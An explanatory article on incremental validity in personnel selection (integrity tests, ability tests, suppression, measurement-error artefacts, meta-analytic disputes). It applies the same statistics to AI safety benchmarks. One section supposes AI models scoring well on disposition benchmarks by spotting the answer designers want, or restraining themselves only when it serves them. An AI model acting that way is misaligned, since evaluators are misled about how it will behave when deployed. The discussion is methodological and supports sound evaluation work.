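# Do disposition measures predict anything beyond general ability? Incremental validity in personnel selection and in AI evaluation

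## What incremental validity means

Incremental validity, a term from psychological testing, is the improvement in predicting an outcome that comes from adding a measure to the predictors already in use. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, judge that it has had the most effect in personnel psychology, the study of how employers select and manage staff. They attribute this to employers knowing fairly exactly which outcomes they want to predict and losing money when they predict badly.

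Incremental validity matters especially for measures of disposition. A disposition score measures what a person tends to do, such as tell the truth or turn up on time, while an ability score measures what the person can do. Employers have long used both. Developers and researchers now score AI models on both too, using some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for general ability and others for safety, honesty or cooperation. In either field, a disposition score may correlate with good outcomes and still not improve predictions of them, because the ability score already provides the same information.

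### An employer with one test and the offer of another

Suppose a chain of shops gives every applicant a test of cognitive ability. A publisher offers the chain an integrity test, a questionnaire that employers use to predict honesty, rule-keeping and related behaviour at work. The publisher has evidence that high scorers later get better ratings from their supervisors. That evidence isn't enough to justify buying the test, because the high scorers may be mostly people who also do well on the ability test, whom the chain would have hired anyway. The chain needs to know whether, of two applicants with the same ability score, the one with the higher integrity score is likely to be the better employee.

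The criterion is the outcome the chain wants to predict. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) sorts the criteria in this field into overall job performance and counterproductive behaviour. Overall job performance usually means a supervisor's rating, and sometimes a production record. Counterproductive behaviour can mean theft alone, or a broad index that also includes absence, lateness, violence, drug use and rule-breaking. An increment is always specific to a criterion, so an integrity test could improve the prediction of theft a good deal without improving the prediction of sales.

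A validity coefficient is the correlation between a measure and the criterion. It is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when the measure predicts the criterion perfectly. The raw coefficient usually understates how well a test would work on applicants, partly because the criterion is measured with error. This error is a serious problem for theft. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, reviewed the evidence on integrity tests. In the theft studies it examined, employers detected theft by between 2 and 10 percent of the people they had hired. Among those who had failed the test, between 73 and 97 percent had no detected theft. Test publishers answered that much theft goes undetected, so some of these people may have stolen, but it is impossible to tell from such data how many did.

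The other cause is that researchers can often study only the people an employer hired, who differ from one another less than applicants do. A corrected validity is the raw coefficient adjusted for error in the criterion and, where researchers have grounds for it, for this narrowed range. Researchers dispute how large the second adjustment should be, and its size can change the conclusions a great deal.

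The chain's existing test measures general mental ability (GMA), also called general cognitive ability, which is what cognitive tests measure in common. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) took GMA as the baseline and asked what each other method added to it. They argued that GMA tests had the highest validity (.51 after correction) and the lowest cost of the methods that suit any job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the validity .20 lower, mainly because they think earlier researchers overcorrected for narrowed range, and they no longer regard ability as the stand-out predictor. GMA is still a sensible baseline for the chain, which already has the scores.

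### What people can do and what they usually do

Integrity tests are either overt or personality-based. Overt tests openly ask applicants about their attitudes to dishonesty and sometimes about their own past thefts. One item in OTA's report is "do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" Personality-based tests use items with no obvious connection to stealing. *Integrity Tests and the Five-Factor Model of Personality* (Marcus, Höft and Riediger, 2006) gives the example "I am more sensible than adventurous". Test developers keep such items because the answers correlated with behaviour at work in earlier data. An employer could instead use an ordinary personality questionnaire to measure conscientiousness, the trait of being dependable, orderly and hard-working.

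All these questionnaires measure typical performance, or what people say they would commonly do, whereas an ability test measures maximum performance, or how well people can solve problems at their best. The psychologist Lee Cronbach described this distinction in 1949 and 1960, and the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) summarizes it. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) applies the distinction to the criterion too, treating typical and maximum performance as two outcomes to predict. A cashier who can balance a till without error may still be careless on an ordinary day, and the employer depends on the cashier's everyday work.

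The distinction between the two kinds of test is less clear in hiring. The Institute of Medicine observes that measures of typical behaviour rarely have correct answers, but that employment tests may have preferred ones. An applicant can therefore try to work out which answer the employer would like. The US Office of Personnel Management warns in *Integrity/Honesty Tests* that the preferred answer to an overt item can be obvious and that faking is always a concern. To the extent that applicants do this, their scores reflect how well they identify the preferred answers rather than how they usually behave.

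In the figures that Schmidt and Hunter used, integrity scores have zero correlation with ability scores. If it took much intelligence to work out which answers an employer wants, the two would rise together. More intelligent applicants therefore seem to have no advantage on integrity tests, though perhaps only because nearly everyone can spot the wanted answers. Either way, if the zero correlation is right, ability can explain little of what an integrity test predicts.

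### Sechrest's requirement

In the 1950s, some testing specialists began to argue that a new test for personnel decisions should add to what the best existing methods could predict. Lee Sechrest turned this into a general requirement in 1963 and, by Hunsley and Meyer's account, was the first to set out the concept of incremental validity. Psychologists already expected a test to agree with other measures of the same trait and to differ from measures of other traits. Sechrest held that a test meant for practical use must also improve on predictions from information that assessors get easily and routinely. At a minimum, it should improve on predictions from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. He also suggested that it should add something to simpler and cheaper tests.

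Researchers usually test for incremental validity with regression, which finds the weights that make a set of scores best predict an outcome. They need an ability score, an integrity score and an outcome measure for each person. First they predict the outcome from ability alone and measure how closely the predictions match the actual outcomes. Then they add the integrity score, recalculate the weights and measure the match again. The increment is the improvement in the match. They report it as ΔR, the rise in the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, or as ΔR², the rise in the share of the variance in outcomes between people that the scores explain.

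Hunsley and Meyer use a hypothetical example to show why a test's own validity is a poor guide to its incremental validity. One test explains 15 percent of the variance in a criterion, a second explains 20 percent, and the two together explain 24 percent. Suppose the first is the chain's ability test and the second is the integrity test it is being offered. The integrity test explains more on its own, and its publisher could truthfully advertise the 20 percent. But the ability test already explains 11 of those 20 points, more than half, so the integrity test adds only 9.

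The order of entry matters because any predictive power the two tests share is credited to the one entered first, which makes the procedure strict on the second. Hunsley and Meyer want researchers to fix the order in advance, based on theory or practice. When software picks the order from the data, its choice tends to reflect chance features of the sample, and the result may not hold up in the next one.

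Some increments are artefacts of how the criterion was measured. If supervisors have seen the integrity scores before they rate their staff, the ratings will partly reflect the scores, and the integrity test will seem more predictive than it is. Something similar happens when one source supplies both the predictor and the outcome. For example, if employees fill in the questionnaire and later report their own thefts, those who like to look good will give favourable answers both times. Neither problem inflates the validity of the ability test, so the comparison favours the questionnaire.

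A test's incremental validity can be real but too small to justify the test's cost. Hunsley and Meyer trace this point to Jerry Wiggins, who made it in 1973. He also warned against applying a result from one setting to another where the outcome is much more or less common. For example, a test that helps a firm where half of new staff leave within a year may do little for a firm where one in twenty leave.

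### Two names for one thing

The jangle fallacy is the mistake of taking two measures for different things because they have different names. Integrity and conscientiousness are an obvious pair to suspect. Publishers of personality-based integrity tests have claimed to measure responsibility, work ethics, moral reasoning, energy level and more, but Ones and colleagues thought that all of these tests might measure conscientiousness, broadly defined. The name "integrity" is weak evidence that the tests measure something else. According to Marcus and colleagues, it replaced earlier labels such as "honesty" long after the best-known tests were in use, and none of the more established tests started from a definition of integrity.

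The data support the suspicion only in part. *Personality variables related to integrity test scores* (1994) compared 180 college students' scores on a broad personality inventory with their scores on two integrity tests, one overt and one personality-based. Conscientiousness was the best single predictor of the integrity scores, but many other traits correlated with them too. Marcus and colleagues asked whether integrity tests measure one very broad trait or several narrow ones. For a personality-based test, they rejected the single broad trait and found strong support for several narrow ones. The evidence for an overt test pointed the same way but was much less clear. "Integrity" is thus a loose name for a family of questionnaires that overlap heavily with conscientiousness but also reflect other traits.

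Testing for incremental validity offers some protection against the jangle fallacy, because a new questionnaire that measured only what an old test already measured without error would add nothing. But every real test has some error. Suppose the chain's ability test is short and misjudges some applicants, and scores on the new questionnaire also depend a little on ability. The questionnaire will then correct some of the ability test's errors and so improve prediction. A researcher may conclude that it measures a distinct trait when the improvement comes only from measuring ability a second time.

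In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) used simulations to show that, under conditions common in psychology, the usual regression analysis very often reports an increment for a construct that has none. Large samples make the problem worse, and in some cases the rate of false findings approaches 100 percent. Sechrest had recognized the problem in 1963 and suggested correcting the correlations for unreliability before looking for the increment. The source of the gain matters for any claim that integrity is something other than ability, though an employer who only wants better predictions may not care about it.

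### The same problem with AI models

For an AI model, the counterpart of GMA is a capability score, a single number for general ability that researchers derive from many benchmarks or from users' preferences between models. The disposition score comes from a safety or cooperation benchmark. The criterion is behaviour in use, such as how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) breaks an agreement or exceeds its permissions.

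A model may score well on the disposition benchmark because of its ability, its disposition, or both. For example, a test might have several models draw on a shared budget that recovers only if they all hold back. One model may hold back because it correctly works out that overspending would ruin everyone, including itself, while another may hold back even when taking more would benefit it. The two could get the same score, but only the second gives us reason to expect restraint when it isn't in the model's interest. Low scores are also ambiguous, since a weak model may drain the budget by miscalculating.

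The problem of preferred answers is probably worse in AI evaluation than in hiring. A multiple-choice question about safe conduct has an answer that the benchmark's designers want, and a more capable model may well be better at finding it. The benchmark would then test maximum performance, although its name suggests typical performance, and treating its scores as a measure of disposition distinct from capability would be a jangle fallacy. The zero correlation from hiring describes people and may not hold for AI models, so researchers have to measure the corresponding figure for models. This is the capabilities correlation, the correlation across models between benchmark scores and the capability score.

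That figure alone doesn't show whether a benchmark is useful. A benchmark that tracks capability closely may still differ from it in the cases that matter, and one that is unrelated to capability may be measuring noise. Only data on a criterion can tell these possibilities apart, which is why the procedure from personnel selection is worth borrowing.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers and is choosing between two equally capable models, one of which has a higher cooperation score. If the score has incremental validity for conduct in negotiations, the firm should choose the higher-scoring model, and it might even accept a somewhat less capable model with a better score. If the score has no incremental validity, the firm should choose on capability and price and focus on limiting what the agent may sign. If cooperation scores merely follow capability, each new generation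 of models will score higher with no change in disposition. A firm that mistakes the higher scores for greater trustworthiness will then give its agents more authority, which is a more serious error than choosing the wrong model.

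## The arithmetic of adding a second predictor

The increment from a disposition score depends on three correlations, and the calculation is the same for job applicants as for AI models. Let r₁ be the correlation between the ability score and the criterion, r₂ the correlation between the disposition score and the criterion, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two scores. If regression gives both scores their best weights, the share of the variance in the criterion that they explain together is:

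R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The square root of R² is the multiple correlation, R, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. O'Neille (2021), in *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation*, derives the formula and shows that R² depends only on the three pairwise correlations. Researchers can therefore calculate an increment from published figures, without individual scores. They can also take the correlations from different studies, if the people in those studies are similar enough.

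### What is left after ability

The formula is easier to understand in two steps. Suppose a researcher standardizes all three measures, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best guess at a person's disposition score is then r₁₂ times that person's ability score. Subtracting the guess from the actual disposition score leaves a remainder, the part that the ability score can't account for. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r₁₂², and its covariance with the criterion is r₂ − r₁·r₁₂. Dividing the covariance by the remainder's standard deviation gives the semipartial correlation, which is the correlation between the remainder and the criterion:

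(r₂ − r₁·r₁₂) / √(1 − r₁₂²)

The square of this number is ΔR². *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) states the general rule that the variance two sets of predictors explain together equals the variance the first set explains alone plus the variance explained by the part of the second set that is uncorrelated with the first.

The disposition score therefore adds nothing when r₂ = r₁·r₁₂. That product is the correlation the score would have with the criterion if it predicted the criterion only through the ability score. So r₂ should be compared with r₁·r₁₂, not zero. The invented cases below show how much this matters.

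| r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | Semipartial | ΔR² | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .00 | .50 | .25 | .71 |
| .50 | .50 | .80 | .17 | .03 | .53 |
| .50 | .40 | .80 | .00 | .00 | .50 |
| .50 | .30 | .80 | −.17 | .03 | .53 |
| .50 | .00 | .60 | −.38 | .14 | .63 |
| .40 | .30 | −.50 | .58 | .33 | .70 |

The disposition score has a validity of .50 in both of the first two rows. It raises R from .50 to .71 in the first row, where it is unrelated to ability, but only to .53 in the second, where it correlates .80 with ability. In the third row, a test with a validity of .40 adds nothing. Schmidt and Hunter report that integrity tests have zero correlation with ability, as in the first row.

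Researchers report increments in several ways, and the numbers aren't interchangeable. A ΔR² of .04 raises R from .50 to .54, or from zero to .20, depending on how much variance ability already explains. Some researchers instead report a partial correlation, whose square is ΔR² divided by the variance that ability left unexplained. If ability already explains 75 percent of the variance, a ΔR² of .04 corresponds to a partial correlation of .40. The second score still explains only another 4 percent of the total variance, even though .40 looks like a strong result.

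### Suppression

In the fourth row of the table, a test that correlates only .30 with the criterion adds exactly as much as the test that correlates .50, but regression gives it a negative weight. Among people with the same ability score, those who score higher on this test tend to do worse on the criterion. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, call this negative suppression. The weight turns negative when r₁₂ exceeds r₂/r₁, which is the no-increment condition rearranged. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses the same boundary to look for suppression in its own regressions. It notes that the variance inflation factor, a common check for overlapping predictors, can't detect suppression because it depends only on r₁₂.

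A predictor can improve prediction even if it is uncorrelated with the criterion. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed this in 1941 and named such variables suppressors. Suppose the shop chain's ability test has long written questions, so scores depend partly on reading speed, which makes no difference to work in the shops. A test of reading speed then correlates zero with job performance but perhaps .60 with the ability test. Subtracting some of the reading score from the ability score removes variation that is irrelevant to the job, and R rises from .50 to .63, as in the fifth row. Pandey and Elliott describe a real case from Walker's (2003) study of administrators' salaries. At private institutions, level of education correlated .014 with salary, yet adding it to the other predictors raised R² from .22 to .36.

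The sixth row shows reciprocal suppression. Both scores are positively correlated with the outcome but negatively correlated with each other. Separately they explain 16 and 9 percent of the variance, and together they explain 49 percent. Because the abler people were less honest on average, each score's relation to the outcome looks weaker when the other score is left out. An employer can create this pattern among its staff by hiring on the total of the two scores, since anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other to be hired.

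Psychologists have often doubted that suppression effects replicate. Paulhus and colleagues (2004) offered shame and guilt as a counterexample. The two correlate positively, but shame goes with more aggression and guilt with less. This is the pattern in the sixth row, with one scale reversed. Pandey and Elliott report data from more than 4,000 students in which guilt alone explained 3 percent of the variance in aggression, and guilt and shame together explained 9 percent.

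Suppression effects still warrant some doubt, because they can depend on very small differences between correlations. In one artificial data set from *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), two predictors each correlated about .07 with the outcome and −.98 with each other, and together they explained 49 percent of the variance. With real data, slight errors in those correlations would greatly change the variance explained. A suppression effect is much more credible if the researcher predicted it or found it again in new data.

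Suppression also means that the increment doesn't always shrink as two tests overlap more. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, two tests explained 15 and 20 percent of the variance separately and 24 percent together. The formula gives two possible correlations between the tests, about .47 and about .97. At .97, the ability test would have a negative weight.

### The false increment from an imperfect ability test

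Measurement error in the ability test, which the discussion so far has ignored, can create an increment even when the second predictor measures no other trait. An invented example shows how large this increment can be.

Suppose true ability correlates .60 with job performance and is the only thing that matters. The employer's ability test has a reliability of .70, meaning that 70 percent of the variance in its scores reflects true differences and the rest is error. A publisher sells a "disposition" test that is really just another ability test and correlates .80 with true ability. The observed correlations are then:

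- ability test and performance: r₁ = .60 × √.70 = .50
- "disposition" test and performance: r₂ = .60 × .80 = .48
- the two tests: r₁₂ = √.70 × .80 = .67

The second test would add nothing if r₂ equaled r₁·r₁₂, which is .34. But r₂ is .48, so the semipartial correlation is .19 and ΔR² is about .04. The "disposition" test therefore improves the prediction even though it doesn't measure any disposition. This false increment falls to about .005 if the first test's reliability is .90 and rises to about .08 if it is .50.

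An employer who observed this increment in data on 100 people would find it statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often such false findings occur for a range of samples and measures. The rate should be 5 percent, but it was 9 percent with 300 people, correlations of .40 and reliabilities of .80, and 76 percent with 30,000 people, correlations of .20 and reliabilities of .40. The rate is usually highest when reliability is moderate, roughly between .30 and .70. Very unreliable measures correlate too weakly with anything to produce a significant result.

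Westfall and Yarkoni use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which rise together because both increase on hot days. They simulated 120 days with known temperatures and people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40. Ice cream sales and drownings correlated .49. Controlling for the ratings reduced the correlation to .33, which was still significant, whereas controlling for the true temperature reduced it to −.02. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict drownings beyond heat in 92 percent of the runs.

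The same mechanism can make the jangle fallacy look statistically justified. Suppose two questionnaires measure exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of .80, and the trait correlates .50 with an outcome. With 300 people, more than 65 percent of ordinary regressions will indicate that each questionnaire predicts the outcome separately from the other. The risk extends beyond hiring. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* raises it for indirect tests of prejudice, whose supporters rely on claims that the tests predict behaviour beyond what self-reports predict.

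### Latent-variable models

The remedy is to control for ability itself rather than for one imperfect score. The simplest way is to correct the correlations for unreliability first, as Sechrest suggested. In the example above, dividing r₁ and r₁₂ by √.70 restores them to .60 and .80. Their product is .48, which equals r₂, so the increment disappears.

A latent-variable model makes this correction as part of the analysis. It requires several measures of ability, such as separate subtests. The model treats the variance the subtests share as the latent variable, true ability, and the rest of each subtest's variance as error. It then relates the outcome to the latent variable. Researchers usually fit such models using structural equation modelling (SEM).

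Westfall and Yarkoni applied SEM to data from 604 adults who had completed two long personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires have scales for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, which in theory measure the same traits. In ordinary regression, both scales for a trait still seemed to contribute separately to predicting many behaviours. With SEM, almost all of these separate contributions disappeared. One questionnaire also has a scale for Honesty-Humility, which its developers believe the other overlooks. Under either method, that scale predicted some behaviours beyond the other questionnaire's five traits, so the correction doesn't remove every increment. But participants reported both their traits and their behaviour, which may have inflated the increments that remained.

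SEM has assumptions of its own. It treats anything the subtests share as ability, so if all of them are timed, working speed becomes part of "true ability" whether or not it belongs there. It normally also assumes that each measure's errors are unrelated to the other measures' errors and to the outcome. If there is only one ability score, the researcher has to supply its reliability. In the example, assuming .80 instead of the correct .70 would leave a false increment of about .01. Assuming .60 would overcorrect and produce a ΔR² of about .03 with a negative weight, which looks like suppression.

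Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes. When they did this for self-reported illegal drug use, Honesty-Humility improved prediction beyond the five traits only if the reliabilities were at least .78. The reliabilities estimated from the data averaged .74, so Westfall and Yarkoni judged the evidence weak at best.

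Correcting for measurement error in the control variable also requires more data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a disposition-like predictor with a true partial correlation of .20 and a control variable closely tied to both the predictor and the outcome. When the control variable had no error, about 200 people gave an 80 percent chance of detecting the increment. The same chance required about 400 people at a reliability of .80 and about 2,300 at .40. For a partial correlation of .10 and a reliability of .40, the required sample appeared to be well into the tens of thousands.

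### Regressing ability out of the score

Before using a disposition score, some researchers regress it on the ability score and present the residual as disposition with ability removed. This looks more thorough than ordinary regression because the residual has a correlation of exactly zero with the ability score.

This is the same calculation, with the same remainder, as in the two-step derivation above. The remainder's correlation with the outcome is the semipartial correlation. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) shows with simulated data that replacing a predictor with its remainder changed how the explained variance was divided between the predictors but left the total unchanged.

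Error in the ability test therefore carries over into the cleaned score. In the example, the cleaned score from the fake disposition test correlates zero with the ability test but .32 with true ability, and it correlates .19 with performance only because of that link to true ability. Regression guarantees the zero correlation in the sample whatever the second test measures, so it isn't evidence that the cleaning worked. Similarly, when researchers remove an AI model's capability score from its safety score, the safety score still partly reflects capability if the capability score is an imperfect measure.

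### Useless predictors in small samples

A second kind of false increment comes from chance. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that R² is the highest squared correlation that any weighted sum of the predictors can reach with the outcome. Adding a predictor can never lower R², because giving it a weight of zero would leave R² unchanged. In practice R² nearly always rises, because even random numbers correlate slightly with the outcome in a given sample and regression fits that chance correlation, which is called overfitting.

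The effect is large when there are few cases. Suppose ability explains 25 percent of the variance in a sample of 20. Adding a column of random numbers will then raise R² by .04 on average, as much as the fake disposition test did. In a sample of 200, the average gain is .004. This matters a good deal for AI evaluation, because each case is a model and there are far fewer models than job applicants.

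Adjusted R² corrects for the average size of this gain. With n cases and k predictors it is:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

In the sample of 20, ability alone has an R² of .25 and an adjusted R² of .21. Adding the random numbers raises R² to .29 but leaves adjusted R² at .21. O'Neille gives a real example in which four predictors of the death rate in 53 small American cities had an R² of .14 and an adjusted R² of .07. Four columns of random numbers would have produced an R² of about .08 on average. The F-test, which accounts for the number of cases and predictors, gave a p-value of .11.

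The adjustment is right only on average, and it accounts only for the predictors in the final equation. A researcher who tries ten useless, mutually uncorrelated disposition scores one at a time has about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant increment for at least one. If the report mentions only that one, adjusted R² will not correct for the other nine.

Cross-validation is a more direct test. The researcher divides the cases into groups, for example five, and estimates the weights on four of them, once with ability alone and once with both scores. The researcher then uses both equations to predict the outcomes in the fifth group, repeats the process until each group has been held out once, and compares the errors. A useless predictor will usually make the predictions slightly worse, so the cross-validated increment can be negative.

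The researcher must choose among candidate scores using only the four groups each time, or the held-out cases will influence the choice. Related cases should also stay together. If one supervisor rated everyone in a shop, the researcher should hold out the whole shop at once, and should do the same with AI models that share a base model. With few cases, the result will still vary a good deal depending on how the cases are divided into groups.

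Cross-validation does not protect against the false increment caused by measurement error. The fake disposition test would easily pass cross-validation in a sample of 10,000, because it is actually a second ability test, and adding a second ability test does improve predictions for new people.

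## Meta-analyses of integrity and conscientiousness tests in hiring

A study of a single employer is usually too small to show whether an integrity test adds anything to an ability test. According to Schmidt and Hunter, validity studies usually had only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation between a test and job performance is .25, about one study in twenty with 55 employees will find a correlation below zero or above .50 by chance. For decades psychologists thought results varied this much because a test's validity really differed between workplaces. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter attributed most of the variation to small samples and other statistical artefacts. Researchers then turned to meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones.

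### The 1993 meta-analysis of integrity tests

Ones and colleagues collected 665 validity coefficients for integrity tests, covering 576,464 data points. They published the analysis as a technical report in 1992 and then in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). Earlier meta-analyses had each covered a single test. About three-quarters of the coefficients came from service industries, mostly retailing. Only 247 came from the published literature, and most of the others came from the tests' publishers and authors.

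For overall job performance, they averaged 222 coefficients and got .34 after correction. They preferred a higher figure, .41, from the 23 studies that best matched how employers use the tests. In these studies, applicants took the test and supervisors rated them after they had started work, which psychologists call a predictive design. In a concurrent design, current employees take the test and researchers collect the ratings at about the same time. Employees have less to gain from faking than applicants do, so a concurrent result may not hold in hiring.

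The raw correlation in the 23 studies averaged .25. Correcting for the low reliability of supervisors' ratings (about .52) raised it to .35, and correcting for the narrower range of scores among the people hired raised it to .41. The corrections therefore contribute almost two-fifths of the final figure. Ones and colleagues concluded that the validity was the same everywhere, because statistical artefacts could account for all the variation among the 23 results.

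That conclusion is based on 6,674 people, a small part of the database. The 23 studies can't have included the largest predictive study of supervisors' ratings, because that study alone had 6,884 people. Its raw validity was .15. If the people in it were applicants, adding it would lower the estimate from .41 to about .33. Predictive studies of existing employees gave .26.

The other 443 coefficients concerned counterproductive behaviour. Their corrected average was .47, but the results varied so widely that this average is a poor guide to how well a test will predict in any particular use. Much of the variation depended on who reported the misconduct. The average was .58 when people reported their own and .32 when the information came from supervisors or company records. For employees who took an overt test and reported on a broad range of their own misconduct at about the same time, the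 corrected correlation was .99. Overt tests sometimes ask about past thefts, so these employees were probably answering similar questions twice.

Validities were lower in studies that tested applicants and later used external evidence to measure misconduct. The corrected validity for broad counterproductive behaviour was .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, overt tests had a validity of only .13. Undetected theft may partly explain this low figure, but Ones and colleagues calculated that assuming a reliability of just .30 for the theft measures would raise the validity only to .20. They suspected that overt tests measure general conscientiousness more than a specific tendency to steal.

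They had much less evidence on how integrity relates to ability. They cited a few studies in which integrity scores had correlations of −.09 to .07 with tests of vocabulary, quantitative skill or general ability, and another in which the scores were unrelated to education. They therefore assumed a correlation of zero and calculated what they called the expected maximum increment over ability. For jobs of medium complexity, this gave a multiple correlation of .65 between performance and the ability and integrity tests together.

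### Where the .65 comes from

Schmidt and Hunter repeated this calculation in 1998 when they compared 19 selection methods. The validity they used for general ability, .51, came from John Hunter's analysis of 515 jobs and more than 32,000 employees for the US Department of Labor. It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62 percent of US jobs. Validity ranged from .23 for completely unskilled jobs to .58 for professional and managerial jobs.

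When two predictors are uncorrelated, their combined validity is the square root of the sum of their squared validities:

- ability and integrity: √(.51² + .41²) = √(.260 + .168) = .65
- ability and conscientiousness: √(.51² + .31²) = √(.260 + .096) = .60

The integrity test raises validity by .14, or 27 percent, and the conscientiousness test raises it by .09, or 18 percent. An employer can't add the two gains, because the tests overlap heavily.

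The integrity test's .14 gain in validity depends heavily on its zero correlation with ability. A work sample test, in which applicants perform part of the job, has a validity of .54, well above the integrity test's .41. But it correlates .38 with ability, so adding it to an ability test raises the combined validity only to .63. If integrity scores correlated .10 with ability instead of zero, the integrity test's gain would fall to .11. At a correlation of .20, the gain would be .09, the same as Schmidt and Hunter reported for conscientiousness.

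Schmidt and Hunter calculated the .65 by combining Hunter's figure for ability, the figure from Ones and colleagues for integrity, and an assumed correlation between the two, rather than by giving one group of people both tests and following their careers. For conscientiousness they used a separate meta-analysis by Mount and Barrick (1995). The people and jobs behind these figures did not match closely. Most of the ability studies tested existing employees in many kinds of work, whereas the .41 for integrity came from applicants. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving both kinds of test to the same people, as the US Army did with soldiers in Project A.

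The combined figure also leaves out differences between jobs. In completely unskilled work, where Hunter put the validity of ability at .23, adding an integrity test with a validity of .41 would raise the total to .47, about double. Ones and colleagues found no sign that integrity tests work less well in simple jobs, although they had few studies of the simplest or most complex jobs. Adding an integrity test could therefore improve validity by more than 27 percent when an employer is filling simple jobs.

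Schmidt and Hunter made the same calculation for performance in training, usually measured by how much trainees learned. They put the validity of ability at .56 and reported that adding an integrity test raised it to .67 and adding a conscientiousness test raised it to .65. The .65 appears to be a small error, because their own validities of .56 for ability and .30 for conscientiousness give .64, a gain of 13 percent, not the 16 percent they reported. The integrity result rests on only eight studies and 2,364 people.

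In 2016, Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer updated Schmidt and Hunter's comparison and expanded it to 31 methods. They again ranked an ability test plus an integrity test among the best combinations, along with an ability test plus a structured interview, in which the interviewer asks a planned set of questions and scores each answer.

### A second meta-analysis with much lower results

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) was the strongest challenge to the .41. Other researchers had complained that many integrity studies lacked rigour and that the evidence depended heavily on unpublished data from test publishers. Van Iddekinge and colleagues therefore included only the 104 studies they found that met professional standards for test validation and that examined the behaviour of individual workers.

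For job performance, the average validity was .12 before correction and .15 after correction for error in the criterion. An illustrative correction for narrowed range raised it to .18, less than half the earlier figure. For training performance, it was .16. If that is right, adding an integrity test to an ability test raises the validity for predicting training performance from .56 by only about .02, not the .11 Schmidt and Hunter reported.

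The average validity for counterproductive behaviour was .32, but validity again varied widely with the source of information. It was .42 when workers reported their own behaviour, .15 when researchers used employee records and .11 when other people reported it. Self-reports may capture misconduct that nobody else noticed, but the correlation may also be inflated because the same workers supply both the test answers and the misconduct reports. The .15 from employee records is more relevant to an employer who wants fewer disciplinary cases.

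Studies by test publishers gave an average validity of .27 for job performance, compared with .12 for studies by other researchers. Ones and colleagues had looked for bias by comparing published and unpublished results and found almost no difference. But that comparison can't rule out bias by test publishers, because both they and independent researchers can have published and unpublished studies. The gap doesn't prove bias either, since publishers may have studied better tests or had better data, but it does mean that employers shouldn't rely on the publishers' results alone.

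Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) replied in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that the new meta-analysis covered only part of the available data and included some scales that weren't integrity tests. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) welcomed the confirmation that the tests are related to counterproductive behaviour and attributed the review's more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

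Van Iddekinge and colleagues defended their choices in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Of the studies from the 1993 meta-analysis that they could obtain, only about 30 percent met their inclusion criteria. Some kinds of study they excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected validities of up to .80 when the criterion was a polygraph test. Excluding these studies seems right for an employer's purposes, because a polygraph result isn't behaviour at work. But their exclusion can't explain the disagreement over job performance, for which polygraph results were not the criterion.

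Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the two meta-analyses disagreed. The most relevant evidence came from predictive studies of applicants, and the two meta-analyses had similar amounts of it, with 23 and 24 studies and roughly 7,000 people each. Sackett and Schmitt judged that the inclusion rules, the corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. They could not check the original data because neither meta-analysis reported enough detail.

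The corrections can't explain much of the disagreement, because the raw averages already differed, at .25 and .11. Applying the larger corrections from 1993 to the .11 would raise it only to about .19. The disagreement must come mainly from which studies the researchers included or how they coded them, though Sackett and Schmitt couldn't identify the difference. Until someone does, the choice between .41 and .18 matters more to an employer than any refinement of the formula.

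### The dispute over narrowed range

The ability test's validity of .51 also came into question, because it includes a large correction for narrowed range. This correction requires the ratio between the standard deviations of applicants' and employees' scores. Few studies report that ratio, so researchers have often averaged it over the studies that do and applied the average to the rest.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that this practice often overcorrects. The ratio normally comes from predictive studies, because concurrent studies don't test applicants. In predictive studies, the employer may have used the test to choose staff, which can greatly narrow the range of scores. In concurrent studies, employees were usually hired on some other basis, so the range is narrowed only to the extent that test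 scores correlate with whatever the employer used.

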